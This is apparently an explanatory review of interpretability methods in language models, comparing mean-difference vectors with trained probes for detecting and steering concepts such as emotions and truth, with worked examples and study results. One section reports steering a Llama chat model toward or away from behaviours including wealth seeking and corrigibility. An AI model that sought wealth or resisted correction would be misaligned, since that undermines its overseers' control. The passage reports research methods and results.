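Hollowell rebuilt the map from the stories' token embeddings to see how much of it shared vocabulary explains. The resulting table of pairwise cosines had a similarity of 0.88 to the one from layer 31 (1 means identical), about the same as the tables from the first 22 layers. The correlation with human valence ratings was 0.48, compared with 0.72 at layer 31. Much of the map therefore comes from the vocabulary, but this part still reflects what the model learned about words, because the embeddings are learned during training. The best evidence that the layers add something is the correlation with arousal ratings, which rose from 0.18 in the embeddings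 to 0.67 at layer 31.

In another test, Hollowell scored 831,703 tokens from documents outside the story collection. Emotions with similar vectors also tended to score highly on the same tokens, and across all pairs of emotions the correlation between vector similarity and score similarity was 0.91. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two vectors that point in almost the same direction will give almost the same scores on most texts. If hidden states varied equally in every direction, the correlation between two emotions' scores would equal the cosine between their vectors. The test shows that the similarities between vectors also appear in other text, but vocabulary could still have produced them.

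### Vectors from pictures

Photographs of faces can be used to test emotion vectors without any story vocabulary. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied three models that accept both text and images. It computed centred means for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise from seven sources: three sets of stories, two sets of real faces, artificial portraits and artificial scenes.

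The first component generally tracked valence, while the match with arousal varied more between sources. The first component explained 30–46% of the variance, only moderately more than the 20% expected for six unrelated emotions. The correlations with valence and arousal are also weak evidence because each is based on six points.

The choice of examples affected the similarities between concepts more than the choice of model did. Tables of pairwise similarities had a median agreement of 0.95 for the same source in different models, and 0.66 for different sources in the same model. Most sources placed disgust near anger and fear near surprise, but one set of face photographs placed disgust closer to happiness, and fear closer to anger.

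Within one model, the text and image vectors for the same emotion had cosines of only 0.15–0.31, but the emotions were related to one another in somewhat similar ways in text and images. Xing and colleagues found the rotation that best aligned five text vectors with their image counterparts, then applied it to the text vector for the sixth emotion. The rotated vector's cosine with its image counterpart was 0.29–0.53 for three of the four image sources, but only 0.08–0.21 for the photographs with the unusual map. Steering with the text vectors while the models processed pictures of faces changed the emotion named in the models' answers about as much as steering with the image vectors did.

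Wybitul and colleagues tested the match between text and images for one concept at a time. They computed a vector from a word such as "Jupiter", then adjusted a plain grey image until its hidden states at the same layer pointed in a similar direction to that vector. They then asked GPT-5, which had played no part in adjusting the image, what the image showed. If GPT-5 recognised Jupiter, the text vector must have matched something visual.

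They did this for over 100 concepts at seven layers of Gemma 3 4B. When the question named the category, GPT-5 recognised about half of the animals and activities, 70% of the seasons (random guessing would get 25%) and 30% of the celebrations at layer 1. Without that hint, it reliably recognised only animals. Some of the images contained written words instead of a picture, so part of the match may come from the model's ability to read text in images.

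Almost no images were recognisable at layers 15 and 20. In a separate test, the vectors for "apple" and "orange" were closer to white noise than to photographs of either fruit around these layers. Another model, InternVL 3 8B, showed no such drop, so the problem may be specific to Gemma. The procedure failed for famous people and nationalities at every layer, but this does not prove that their text and image representations differ, because it may have missed a suitable image.

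### How the baseline changes the map

The cosine of −1 between joy and gloom in the four-emotion example depends on using the average emotion as the baseline. Suppose the vectors also have a third coordinate, which is 5 for all emotional stories and 0 for neutral text. Measured from neutral text, joy is (3, 1, 5) and gloom is (−3, −1, 5), and their cosine is 0.43.

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, computed centred means for 171 emotions in Llama 3.1 8B and measured how each would change the scores of possible next tokens. For all five pairs of opposites tested, such as happy and sad, the two emotions' changes had a negative dot product. This shows only that the emotions in each pair differ from the average emotion in opposing ways.

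The choice of baseline matters less for the clusters and principal components, which would be the same with any baseline provided that the researcher does not rescale or otherwise alter the vectors after subtracting it. Subtracting the same baseline from every vector leaves the distances between them unchanged, and k-means uses only those distances. Principal component analysis subtracts the average of the vectors anyway. The list of concepts still affects the results, as those for arousal show.

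### Why probes give a different map

A probe trained to distinguish "afraid" from "anxious" doesn't capture what the two emotions share. Suppose the average hidden states are (3, 1, 0) for afraid, (3, 0, 1) for anxious and (0, 0, 0) for calm. The first number might represent a sense of threat, and the other two whatever is specific to each emotion. After subtracting the calm average, the afraid and anxious vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9 because both have a large threat component. If the examples in each group vary equally in all directions, a probe trained on afraid against anxious will point along (0, 1, −1), which has no threat component.

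Adding calm texts to the negative examples does not solve the problem. The direction that separates afraid from both anxious and calm with the widest gap is (0.3, 1, −0.9), and the corresponding direction for anxious is (0.3, −0.9, 1). Their cosine is −0.9, so the probes point in nearly opposite directions although the emotions are very similar. The mean-difference vector for afraid, which subtracts the average of the other two emotions, is (1.5, 1, −0.5). Its cosine with the corresponding vector for anxious is 0.36.

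The difference arises because the mean difference gives both negative groups equal weight, while the probe concentrates on the group that is hardest to separate. Among 171 emotions, a probe for "afraid" would concentrate on separating it from "scared" and "frightened". A low cosine between two probe directions can therefore mean that the concepts are unrelated, or that they are so similar that each probe cancels what the concepts share. Probes also adjust for covariance, which changes their directions further.

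### Categories and hierarchies

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) developed a theory of how the vectors for concepts such as "animal", "mammal" and "bird" should be related. They used the model's unembedding vectors rather than averaged hidden states. Each token in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector, whose dot product with the final hidden state gives that token's score as the next token. They first subtracted the average unembedding vector from each one, then rescaled the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction (whitening).

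In one theory, adding the "animal" vector to a hidden state should make animal words more likely without favouring one animal over another. This raises each token's score by the dot product of its vector with the "animal" vector. All animal words must therefore have the same dot product with the "animal" vector, and the origin can be set so that all other words have a dot product of zero.

This requirement leads to a simple geometry. Suppose that animal is (3, 0, 0), mammal is (3, 1, 0) and bird is (3, 0, 1). Animal and mammal have a high cosine similarity, 0.95. But the difference between mammal and animal, (0, 1, 0), is at a right angle to animal, and so is the difference between mammal and bird, (0, 1, −1). Without these right angles, making the output more about animals would also favour mammals over birds. A set of alternatives such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish forms a polytope,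 a shape with one corner for each alternative.

To estimate a concept's vector, Park and colleagues took the whitened vectors of its words and computed their average *m* and covariance matrix *C*. The estimate is

*d* = *C*⁻¹*m* / ‖*C*⁻¹*m*‖

vector = (*d*·*m*) *d*

where ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. Multiplying by *C*⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the concept's own words differ, so that their scores are more equal. The second line sets the vector's length to the average score. A Fisher discriminant uses a similar adjustment, but this estimate has no separate contrast class. The vector for "mammal" can therefore keep what mammals share with birds. Some concepts had as few as 50 words in a space of 2,048 dimensions, which is too few to invert the covariance matrix directly, so the researchers used a regularised estimate of it and a substitute for the inverse.

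They tested the theory on Gemma-2B with 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They estimated each concept's vector from some of its words and then scored the held-out words. These scored close to the predicted value, while random words scored near zero. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words. In slides on the same work, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) report that cosines between concepts also reflect their distances in the WordNet hierarchy. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports a similar structure for languages. For example, the differences among Germanic languages were roughly perpendicular to the direction for the Germanic family as a whole.

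*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that these right angles reveal little about the model. The post reports that Park and colleagues' code produces the same geometry for categories made of random objects, and for animal categories in a model with random, untrained unembedding vectors. The cosine between two random directions in 2,048 dimensions is typically about 0.02 above or below zero, so nearly all such pairs are close to a right angle. The post also reports that the directions for joy and sadness were at right angles, not opposite.

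Whitening contributes to this. In the four-emotion example, it divides the first number of each vector by 3, so joy becomes (1, 1), serenity (1, −1) and terror (−1, 1). The cosine between joy and serenity falls from 0.8 to 0, and that between joy and terror rises from −0.8 to 0. Whitening removes the dominance of valence, which had made some emotions look similar and others opposed.

The objection is convincing for the right angles and the polytopes, but it doesn't explain the results for held-out words. A random category gives no basis for predicting which new words belong to it, and the shuffled vectors didn't predict this. The unshuffled vectors therefore contain information about category membership.

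*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) explains the hierarchy differently, deriving its geometry from how often words appear near one another in text. It finds the same successive splits between categories in language models. On this account, the hierarchy is real but does not require exact right angles, and a model can learn it from the statistics of its training text.

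## Why does a trained probe point away from the mean difference?

Hidden states vary for many reasons besides the concept. The mean difference doesn't account for this variation, but a probe has to separate individual texts despite it. If an unrelated feature raises some texts' scores and lowers others', training changes the probe's direction to reduce that feature's effect. The probe then detects the concept better, but its weights depend on the unrelated feature as well as the concept.

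### A feature that gets in the way

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied how Llama 2 models represent simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". They describe a scenario in which a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two directions are not at a right angle. The unrelated feature varies among both true and false statements. In this scenario, logistic regression returns a direction that differs from the truth direction.

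Suppose true statements have an average hidden state of (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0). The mean difference is then *D* = (2, 0). Let the unrelated feature be how formal the statement sounds. Each unit of formality shifts the hidden state by (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.71, 0.71). Formality has an average of 0 and a variance of 4 in both groups, and random noise adds a variance of 1 to each coordinate.

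Without noise, a true statement that is 2 units less formal than average has the hidden state (1, 0) − 2 × (0.71, 0.71) = (−0.41, −1.41). Its score along the mean difference is −0.41, so it looks false. The second number has the same average for true and false statements, so it can't be used to detect truth by itself. But it indicates that this statement is informal, and a probe can use it to correct the first number. The weights (1.2, −0.8) give the statement a score of about 0.6, which puts it on the true side.

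### The Fisher discriminant

These weights come from the mean difference and the within-class covariance *S*, which records how hidden states vary around their own group's average. Formality contributes a variance of 2 to each number and a covariance of 2 between them. The noise adds 1 to each variance. Written row by row, the matrix is

*S* = [[3, 2], [2, 3]]

If the two groups have different covariance matrices, *S* is their average, weighted by the number of examples in each.

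For any set of weights *w*, the gap between the two groups' average scores is *w*·*D*, and the variance of the scores within a group is *w*·(*Sw*). The Fisher discriminant is the *w* that makes the gap as large as possible relative to the spread. It maximises

(*w*·*D*)² / *w*·(*Sw*)

and the solution is *w* = *S*⁻¹*D*, or any positive multiple of it. Marks and Tegmark explain the formula through whitening, this time based on the variation among statements with the same label. In the whitened space no direction has less spread than another, so the mean difference is the best choice. Converting the scores back to the original coordinates turns the whitened mean difference into *S*⁻¹*D*.

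In the example,

*S*⁻¹ = (1/5) × [[3, −2], [−2, 3]]

*S*⁻¹*D* = (1/5) × (6, −4) = (1.2, −0.8)

This vector is 33.7 degrees away from *D*. When both vectors have length 1, the mean difference gives a gap of 2 between the average scores and a standard deviation of 1.73 within each group. The Fisher discriminant gives a gap of 1.66 and a standard deviation of 1.07. It gives up 17% of the gap and removes 38% of the spread. If the scores follow normal distributions,

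AUROC = Φ(gap / (√2 × standard deviation))

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The result is 0.79 along the mean difference and 0.86 along the Fisher discriminant.

Tilting further from *D* would not help. The direction (1, −1)/√2 is 45 degrees from *D* and at a right angle to the formality direction, so formality has no effect on its scores. But it reduces the gap to 1.41, and its AUROC is 0.84. The Fisher discriminant is a compromise between cancelling formality and keeping the gap. The best direction would move towards 45 degrees if formality varied more, and would be *D* itself if formality did not vary.

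The size and direction of the tilt therefore depend on the unrelated feature. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) argues that such distractors largely determine the direction of a linear model's weights. If the covariance in the example were −2 instead of 2, the Fisher discriminant would be (1.2, 0.8), 67 degrees from the previous one, while the mean difference would stay the same.

A researcher can check that covariance causes the tilt by shuffling the first numbers among the statements within each group, then separately shuffling the second numbers. This removes the covariance but leaves the means and variances unchanged. After the shuffle, the Fisher discriminant in the example points along *D*.

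### When logistic regression gives the same direction

Marks and Tegmark prove that, given unlimited data, logistic regression arrives at *S*⁻¹*D* if both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix. It does this without computing *S*, by searching for weights that predict the labels well.

The reason is that logistic regression assumes the log-odds of the label to be a linear function, *w*·*h* + *b*. For a normal distribution with mean μ, the logarithm of the density at *h* is

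−½ (*h* − μ)·*S*⁻¹(*h* − μ) + constant

To get the log-odds, subtract this expression for false statements from the one for true statements. The term *h*·*S*⁻¹*h* appears in both and cancels, which leaves

log-odds = (*S*⁻¹*D*)·*h* + constant

In the example, the constant is zero if there are as many true statements as false ones. A statement at (1, 0), the mean of the true statements, has log-odds of 1.2 of being true, which is a probability of 0.77. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* points out that under these assumptions no other score, even a nonlinear one, has a higher AUROC.

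If the two groups have different covariance matrices, the quadratic terms don't cancel and the ideal boundary is curved. The Fisher discriminant and logistic regression can then give different linear approximations to that boundary. The Fisher discriminant depends only on the means and covariances, whereas logistic regression gives the most influence to examples it classifies wrongly or with little confidence.

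Marks and Tegmark use the name "mass-mean" for two different probes. The plain version scores a hidden state by its dot product with *D*. The other, "IID mass-mean", uses *S*⁻¹*D*, which is the Fisher discriminant. (IID stands for "independent and identically distributed", meaning that the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples.) They use the IID version when they test a probe on held-out statements from its own data set, and the plain version when they test it on other data sets. High mass-mean accuracy within one data set is therefore evidence about a covariance-adjusted probe, and does not show that the mean difference would detect truth equally well.

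### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give an example with two measurement channels. The first picks up a brain signal plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The two weights are equal in magnitude, although the second channel contains none of the signal. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

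The irrelevant channel can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and the second has a correlation of 0.04, but the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The classifier's score has a correlation of 0.92 with the label.

Haufe and colleagues call a vector of weights a filter, because its job is to extract a signal and suppress everything else. They call the vector that describes how the signal appears in the data a pattern. A filter can be converted into its pattern by a single multiplication:

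pattern ∝ (total covariance) × filter

The total covariance measures variation around the overall average, so it includes the difference between the two groups. Multiplying it by the filter gives the covariance of each number in the hidden state with the filter's score, which shows which numbers rise and fall with the score, whatever their weights in the filter.

If the example has equally many true and false statements, the difference between the groups adds 1 to the variance of the first number:

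[[4, 2], [2, 3]] × (1.2, −0.8) = (3.2, 0)

The pattern is parallel to the mean difference. The second number has a weight of −0.8 in the filter but no covariance with the score, because the weight only cancels formality. The pattern is also parallel to the mean difference for any other means and any invertible *S*. If a share π of the examples have the concept, multiplying a vector *w* by the total covariance gives *Sw* + π(1 − π)(*D*·*w*)*D*. For *w* = *S*⁻¹*D*, the first term is *D* and the second is a positive multiple of *D*.

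*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applies this distinction to concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues had taken from classifier weights. It reverses the usual regression by predicting each number in the hidden state from the concept label. With two labels, the result is the mean difference. The method also works for concepts with more than two levels, such as a rating from 1 to 5, where there is no single pair of means to subtract.

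Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 data sets, each with 1,000 measurements from 64 channels. A disturbance made up 60% of the data and the signal made up 10%. The filter weights from ordinary logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the signal's true pattern. After the weights were converted to patterns, the correlations were 0.96–0.99 for all the classifiers they tested. However, if a classifier extracts the signal poorly, its score also contains leftover noise, which will appear in the pattern.

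Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, made the comparison in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They took hidden states from the model's step-by-step reasoning and copied each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately. Their probes predicted whether this would produce the correct answer. Across 150 probes, covering 25 tasks at three layers in each model, the median cosine between the pattern and the mean difference was 0.99. The median cosine between the probe weights and the pattern was only 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen, or angles of 73 and 77 degrees.

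The 0.99 is close to what the algebra predicts, so it mainly confirms that the theory's assumptions are good enough for these data. The angles are more informative, because the algebra allows any angle below 90 degrees. The probe weights were also less stable than the mean difference. The researchers trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two versions that differed most. The median cosine between those two versions was 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen for the weights, against 0.99 for the mean difference. Any two versions shared three-quarters of their training questions, so probes trained on entirely separate questions would probably differ more.

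### Reading a feature and writing it

The difference between filters and patterns matters for steering because a steering vector changes the hidden state instead of measuring it. A feature's write direction is the direction in which the hidden state moves when the feature increases. Its read direction is the one whose dot product with the hidden state measures the feature.

In the example, the model writes truth along (1, 0) and formality along (1, 1)/√2. Without noise, a hidden state (*x*, *y*) can be decomposed into

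truth = *x* − *y*

formality = √2 × *y*

The read direction for truth must be at a right angle to the write direction for formality, or the measurement would change with formality. It is therefore parallel to (1, −1), 45 degrees from truth's write direction. With many features, the write directions are the columns of a matrix, and the read directions are the rows of its inverse. A feature's read and write directions coincide only when its write direction is at a right angle to all the others.

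The mean difference points along truth's write direction. The trained probe points between that direction and the noise-free read direction, because cancelling formality completely would make the probe more sensitive to noise.

The formulas for truth and formality also give the effect of adding each vector to a hidden state. A step of length 1 along the mean difference adds (1, 0), which raises truth by 1 and leaves formality unchanged. A step of length 1 along the probe adds (0.83, −0.55), which raises truth more, by 1.39, but also lowers formality by 0.78, or 0.57 per unit of truth. A model steered with the probe might therefore treat a statement as both truer and less formal.

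This argument for steering with the mean difference depends on two assumptions. The first is that the unrelated feature has the same average in both groups. Suppose true statements are 1 unit more formal than false ones on average. The mean difference then becomes (2, 0) + (0.71, 0.71) = (2.71, 0.71), which is 15 degrees away from truth's write direction. Steering with it also makes the text more formal. The probe doesn't solve this problem, because formality now helps predict the label and the probe relies on it more. Its score rises by 0.48 per unit of formality, compared with 0.28 before.

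The second assumption is that later layers respond to truth and formality as separate features. The algebra describes how the features shift the hidden states in the data, but not how later layers use those states. If later layers responded only to the direction (1, −1), a step along the probe would have a larger effect than an equally long step along the mean difference. Finding out which vector steers better therefore requires steering the model with each one and comparing the outputs.

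### Fewer examples than dimensions

The example has two dimensions and an exact covariance matrix. In practice, researchers often have 1,000 labelled texts and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. With two classes, a within-class covariance matrix estimated from that many texts can capture variation in at most 998 independent directions. In the other directions, of which there are at least 3,098, texts with the same label appear not to vary. The matrix is therefore singular, meaning it has no inverse, so *S*⁻¹*D* is undefined.

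The missing variation is an artefact of the sample. New texts will vary in those directions too, but we cannot estimate how much from the training data. Along a direction with no measured variation, even a tiny gap between the two means separates the training texts perfectly.

Logistic regression has a related problem. With so many dimensions, some set of weights usually classifies every training text correctly. Doubling those weights makes every prediction more confident, which reduces the training loss further, so no set of weights is best. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *RAPTOR* that the weights then keep growing until the software reaches its iteration limit or runs into numerical trouble.

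As the weight vector's length grows without limit, its direction approaches the maximum-margin direction, which separates the two groups with the widest possible gap. This direction depends only on the texts closest to the boundary, so adding a few unusual texts there can change it, while adding many typical ones may not.

Both problems occur in the toy data for fear. The frightening texts were at (4, 1) and (6, 3) and the calm ones at (1, 2) and (3, 4). Within each group, the two numbers rise by the same amount, so *S* = [[1, 1], [1, 1]], which has no inverse. The weights (1, −1) with a constant of −1 gave the frightening texts a probability of 0.88. Doubling the weights and the constant raises it to 0.98, and doubling them again raises it to 0.9997, but the direction stays the same.

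### From the probe to the mean difference

A standard remedy for a singular covariance matrix is to add the same amount λ to the variance of every number:

*w*(λ) = (*S* + λ*I*)⁻¹*D*

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and the sum has an inverse for any λ above zero. Adding λ*I* has the same effect as adding noise that is equally strong in every direction. The more of this noise there is, the less a probe gains by cancelling any particular feature. When λ is very large, λ*I* outweighs *S*, and *w*(λ) points along *D*. As λ increases from zero, the direction of *w*(λ) therefore moves continuously from the Fisher discriminant to the mean difference.

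In the truth example, *w*(λ) is proportional to (3 + λ, −2):

| λ | Angle from *D* | AUROC | Truth, per unit step | Formality, per unit step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher discriminant) | 33.7° | 0.86 | +1.39 | −0.78 |
| 3 | 18.4° | 0.84 | +1.26 | −0.45 |
| 30 | 3.5° | 0.80 | +1.06 | −0.09 |
| Infinite (mean difference) | 0° | 0.79 | +1.00 | 0 |

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses this family to measure detection and steering at many points between the two ends. It expresses λ as a multiple of the average within-class variance per dimension. This average is 3 in the example, about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4,000–7,000 in Gemma 3 12B, so raw values of λ would not be comparable across models. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, directions at the probe end had cosines of 0.25–0.46 with the mean difference, which are angles of 63–76 degrees. The angle in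 the example is about half as large.

When *S* is singular, there is no Fisher discriminant, and as λ shrinks the family approaches the part of *D* that is perpendicular to every difference between training texts with the same label. All training texts in a group therefore have the same score along this direction. For the fear data, the texts in each group differ along (1, 1), and removing that component from *D* = (3, −1) leaves (2, −2). This is also the maximum-margin direction, but in larger data sets the two usually differ, because the maximum-margin direction depends only on the texts closest to the boundary, while the family's limit depends on all of them.

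### Ridge penalties

Most researchers who train a probe never compute this family, but they get a similar effect from a ridge penalty, which adds (λ/2)‖*w*‖² to the error that training minimises and so penalises large weights. The penalty guarantees a single finite solution even when the texts are perfectly separable. The penalised solution is exactly a member of the family if the probe is a linear regression that predicts labels of 0 and 1, and approximately one if the probe is a logistic regression.

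A logistic regression probe with a very strong penalty also points almost along the mean difference. The penalty keeps the weights close to zero, where the probe gives almost the same probability to every text. Starting from zero weights, a small step along the mean difference reduces the error fastest, and the penalty stops the weights from going much further.

Gao and colleagues describe a typical procedure:

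1. Subtract the average from each number in the hidden states and divide by its standard deviation.
2. Train a probe for each of several penalty strengths.
3. Keep the strength that gives the highest accuracy on a separate validation set, and retrain the probe on the training and validation data together.
4. Divide each weight by the standard deviation from step 1 to return to the original units, then scale the vector to length 1.

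Because of step 1, a probe trained with a strong penalty approaches, in the original units, the mean difference with each number divided by its variance. If some numbers in the hidden state vary much more than others, this vector can point in a quite different direction from *D*.

The penalty also makes the direction more reproducible. Gao and colleagues repeated the procedure 20 times, dropping a random 20% of the examples each time. The average absolute cosine between the resulting directions was 0.87–0.98, depending on the model and data set. In their mathematical analysis, they split the probe into a part along the true direction and a random part at a right angle to it. A suitable penalty shrinks the random part relative to the part along the true direction.

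A reproducible probe can still be far from the mean difference. The analysis assumes inputs that vary equally in every direction, in which case the two would point the same way given enough data. It therefore accounts for disagreement caused by too little data, but not for the tilt caused by covariance, which remains with unlimited data. Mehrafarin and Konstas also used ridge penalties, chosen by their effect on held-out AUROC, and their probes were still more than 70 degrees from the pattern. In simulations by Haufe and colleagues, a ridge penalty raised the correlation between the weights and the true pattern from 0.44 to 0.76, while the conversion achieved at least 0.96.

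### When the means coincide

If the two groups have the same average hidden state, *D* is zero and so is *S*⁻¹*D*. In that case, no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than guessing the same probability for every text. Belrose and colleagues proved this theorem in 2023, and Marks and Tegmark restate it. It holds for any loss that is a convex function of the probe's output, such as the cross-entropy that logistic regression minimises. A function is convex if its value at the average of several outputs is never higher than the average of its values at those outputs.

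A linear probe's average output over a group equals its output at the group's average hidden state. If two groups have the same average hidden state, the probe's average output is therefore the same number *c* for both. Because the loss is convex, replacing every output with *c* cannot raise the average loss in either group, so a constant guess of *c* is at least as good as the probe.

For cross-entropy, the converse also holds. If the means differ, a researcher can start from the best constant guess and use a positive multiple of *D* as the weights. This raises the average output for texts with the concept relative to the others, and the loss falls if the multiple is small enough. A linear probe can therefore beat a constant guess exactly when the means differ. When they do, covariance affects how well the probe can perform and which direction is best.

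The theorem does not apply to accuracy or AUROC. Suppose nine in ten texts with the concept score 1 and the rest score −9, while nine in ten texts without it score −1 and the rest score 9. Both groups average 0, but a classifier that labels positive scores as the concept is right 90% of the time, and the AUROC is 0.81. Its cross-entropy is no better than a constant guess because the few errors are so far on the wrong side. Nonlinear classifiers can also separate groups with identical means, for example when one group surrounds the other.

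The theorem also determines which direction to remove from the hidden states to erase a concept, as researchers do to test whether a model relies on it. A projection that removes a single dimension has to remove the mean difference to leave no information that a linear probe could use. In the truth example, removing *D* leaves only the second number, which has the same distribution for true and false statements, so the AUROC falls to 0.5. Removing the probe direction instead leaves a difference of (0.62, 0.92) between the two means, and a new probe trained on what remains has an AUROC of 0.64.

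## Which works better on the same data, the probe or the mean difference?

In most comparisons, the probe and the mean difference detect concepts about equally well, but the mean difference steers better. The size of its advantage is less certain, because the two vectors had different lengths in most studies, and a longer vector usually changes the model's output more.

### Early comparisons on truth and pleasantness

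Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make Meta's LLaMA models answer questions more truthfully. They worked on attention heads, the units that operate in parallel within each layer's attention, rather than on the whole residual stream. They trained a probe on each head's output, chose the heads with the most accurate probes, and shifted those heads' outputs while the model wrote. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, shifting along the mean difference gave a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness of 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for shifting along the probe weights. They tuned the strength separately for each vector but did not keep the side effects equal.

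Another experiment from 2023 used a Llama 2 chat model and pairs of short scenarios, one more pleasant than the other. Logistic regression picked the more pleasant scenario most accurately, at about 83%. Subtracting the hidden states for "Hate" from those for "Love" gave a direction that reached about 78% without any training data, and random directions reached about 60%. In a middle layer, the logistic regression direction had a low cosine similarity with the other methods' directions, which were similar to one another and included the mean difference. Logistic regression also steered noticeably worse in later layers. All the steering vectors had the same length, so differences in length can't explain this.

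Marks and Tegmark compared logistic regression and the mean difference with contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method. It takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values and looks for a direction along which the two statements in each pair are far apart. The researchers used each method to find a direction from statements on one subject, such as cities, and tested it on other subjects. The mean difference was less accurate than the other two methods in the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, but all three were similarly accurate in the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters.

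They then tested whether each direction could change the model's judgement. The model read two statements about the meanings of Spanish words, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, and had to label a third. The researchers added a vector to the hidden states at the end of the third statement. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. These are the effects on false statements:

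| Statements used to find the vector | Probe, 13B | Mean difference, 13B | Probe, 70B | Mean difference, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The mean difference had the larger effect in every row, though often by a small margin in the 70B model. Contrast-consistent search gave results close to those of logistic regression. When the researchers subtracted the vectors to make true statements look false, the mean difference had a larger effect than logistic regression in every comparison in the 13B model but in only two of five in the 70B model.

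Part of the gap may come from the lengths of the vectors. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement would give the same probe output as the average true statement. This rule keeps the mean difference at its full length and makes the probe's vector cos φ times as long, where φ is the angle between the two. At 75 degrees, which is within the range other researchers have measured, the probe's vector would be about a quarter as long.

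The last row of the table shows that a vector can have a large effect in this test without representing truth. The vector in that row comes from text that ends in either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. On some data sets, probes trained on this text detected truth worse than chance. But in the Spanish statements, truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95, so a vector for likelihood may be enough to change the model's label.

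### Seven behaviours at one layer

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared the vectors at the same layer of a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. They used seven behaviours, including refusal, wealth seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Each example was a question with two possible answers, followed by the letter of one of them, so the positive and negative versions differed only in that letter.

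They proved that the mean difference is the best vector in one specific sense. If *h*₊ and *h*₋ are the hidden states of a matching pair, the vector *v* that makes the average of

‖*h*₊ − *h*₋ − *v*‖²

as small as possible is the average of *h*₊ − *h*₋. This theorem is about the distance between hidden states, so it does not guarantee the best effect on the model's output.

On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference did best for all seven behaviours. The model chose the target answer 62–90% of the time with the mean difference and 36–82% with the probe. But the vectors again had different lengths, because the mean difference kept its natural length while the probe's vector was scaled to one standard deviation of the hidden states along its direction. Im and Li chose the best multiplier for each from six values between 0.5 and 3. In their plot for corrigibility, the two directions were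 similar but the probe's vector was much shorter, and they attribute its smaller effect to this. If the probe needed a multiplier above 3, they would not have found it.

The result was closer when the model wrote its own answers and GPT-4 rated them from 1 to 10. The researchers measured the gap in ratings between adding a vector and subtracting it. The mean difference did better for four behaviours and the probe for three. For corrigibility, the gap was 7.58 points with the probe and 2.28 with the mean difference. These tests used a multiplier of 1, so neither vector's strength was tuned.

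The mean difference also did more damage on multiple-choice questions where the unsteered model already favoured the target answer. It lowered that answer's probability by 7–53 percentage points, depending on the behaviour, while the probe raised it by 1–12 points. The mean difference still had the best overall results because it corrected so many answers on the other questions.

### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger benchmark that tests detection and steering with the same vectors. It covers two layers in each of two instruction-tuned Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each of the four layers has 500 concepts, such as "terms related to programming errors and error handling".

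Each concept has 144 training examples, half of them positive. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the positive examples by responding to instructions and working the concept into each response. The negative examples are the Gemma model's own responses to other instructions, and are the same for every concept.

The test set for detection has about 72 texts per concept and includes hard negatives, which contain a word related to the concept but used in an unrelated sense. For a concept about rivers, a hard negative might mention a bank that lends money. The training data has no hard negatives.

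Every method scores each token, and the researchers combine these scores into one for the text. They say they take the maximum over tokens when they describe the benchmark, but they describe a mean in their results section. They measure detection by AUROC.

For steering, the model responds to ten everyday instructions per concept while the researchers add a vector. GPT-4o-mini then rates three things as 0, 1 or 2: how well the response incorporates the concept (*c*), whether it is related to the instruction (*i*) and how fluent it is (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

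3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

or 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 therefore give 1.5, but a fluent, relevant response that ignores the concept gets 0. For each concept, the researchers try 14 strengths, pick the best one on half of the instructions and report the score on the other half.

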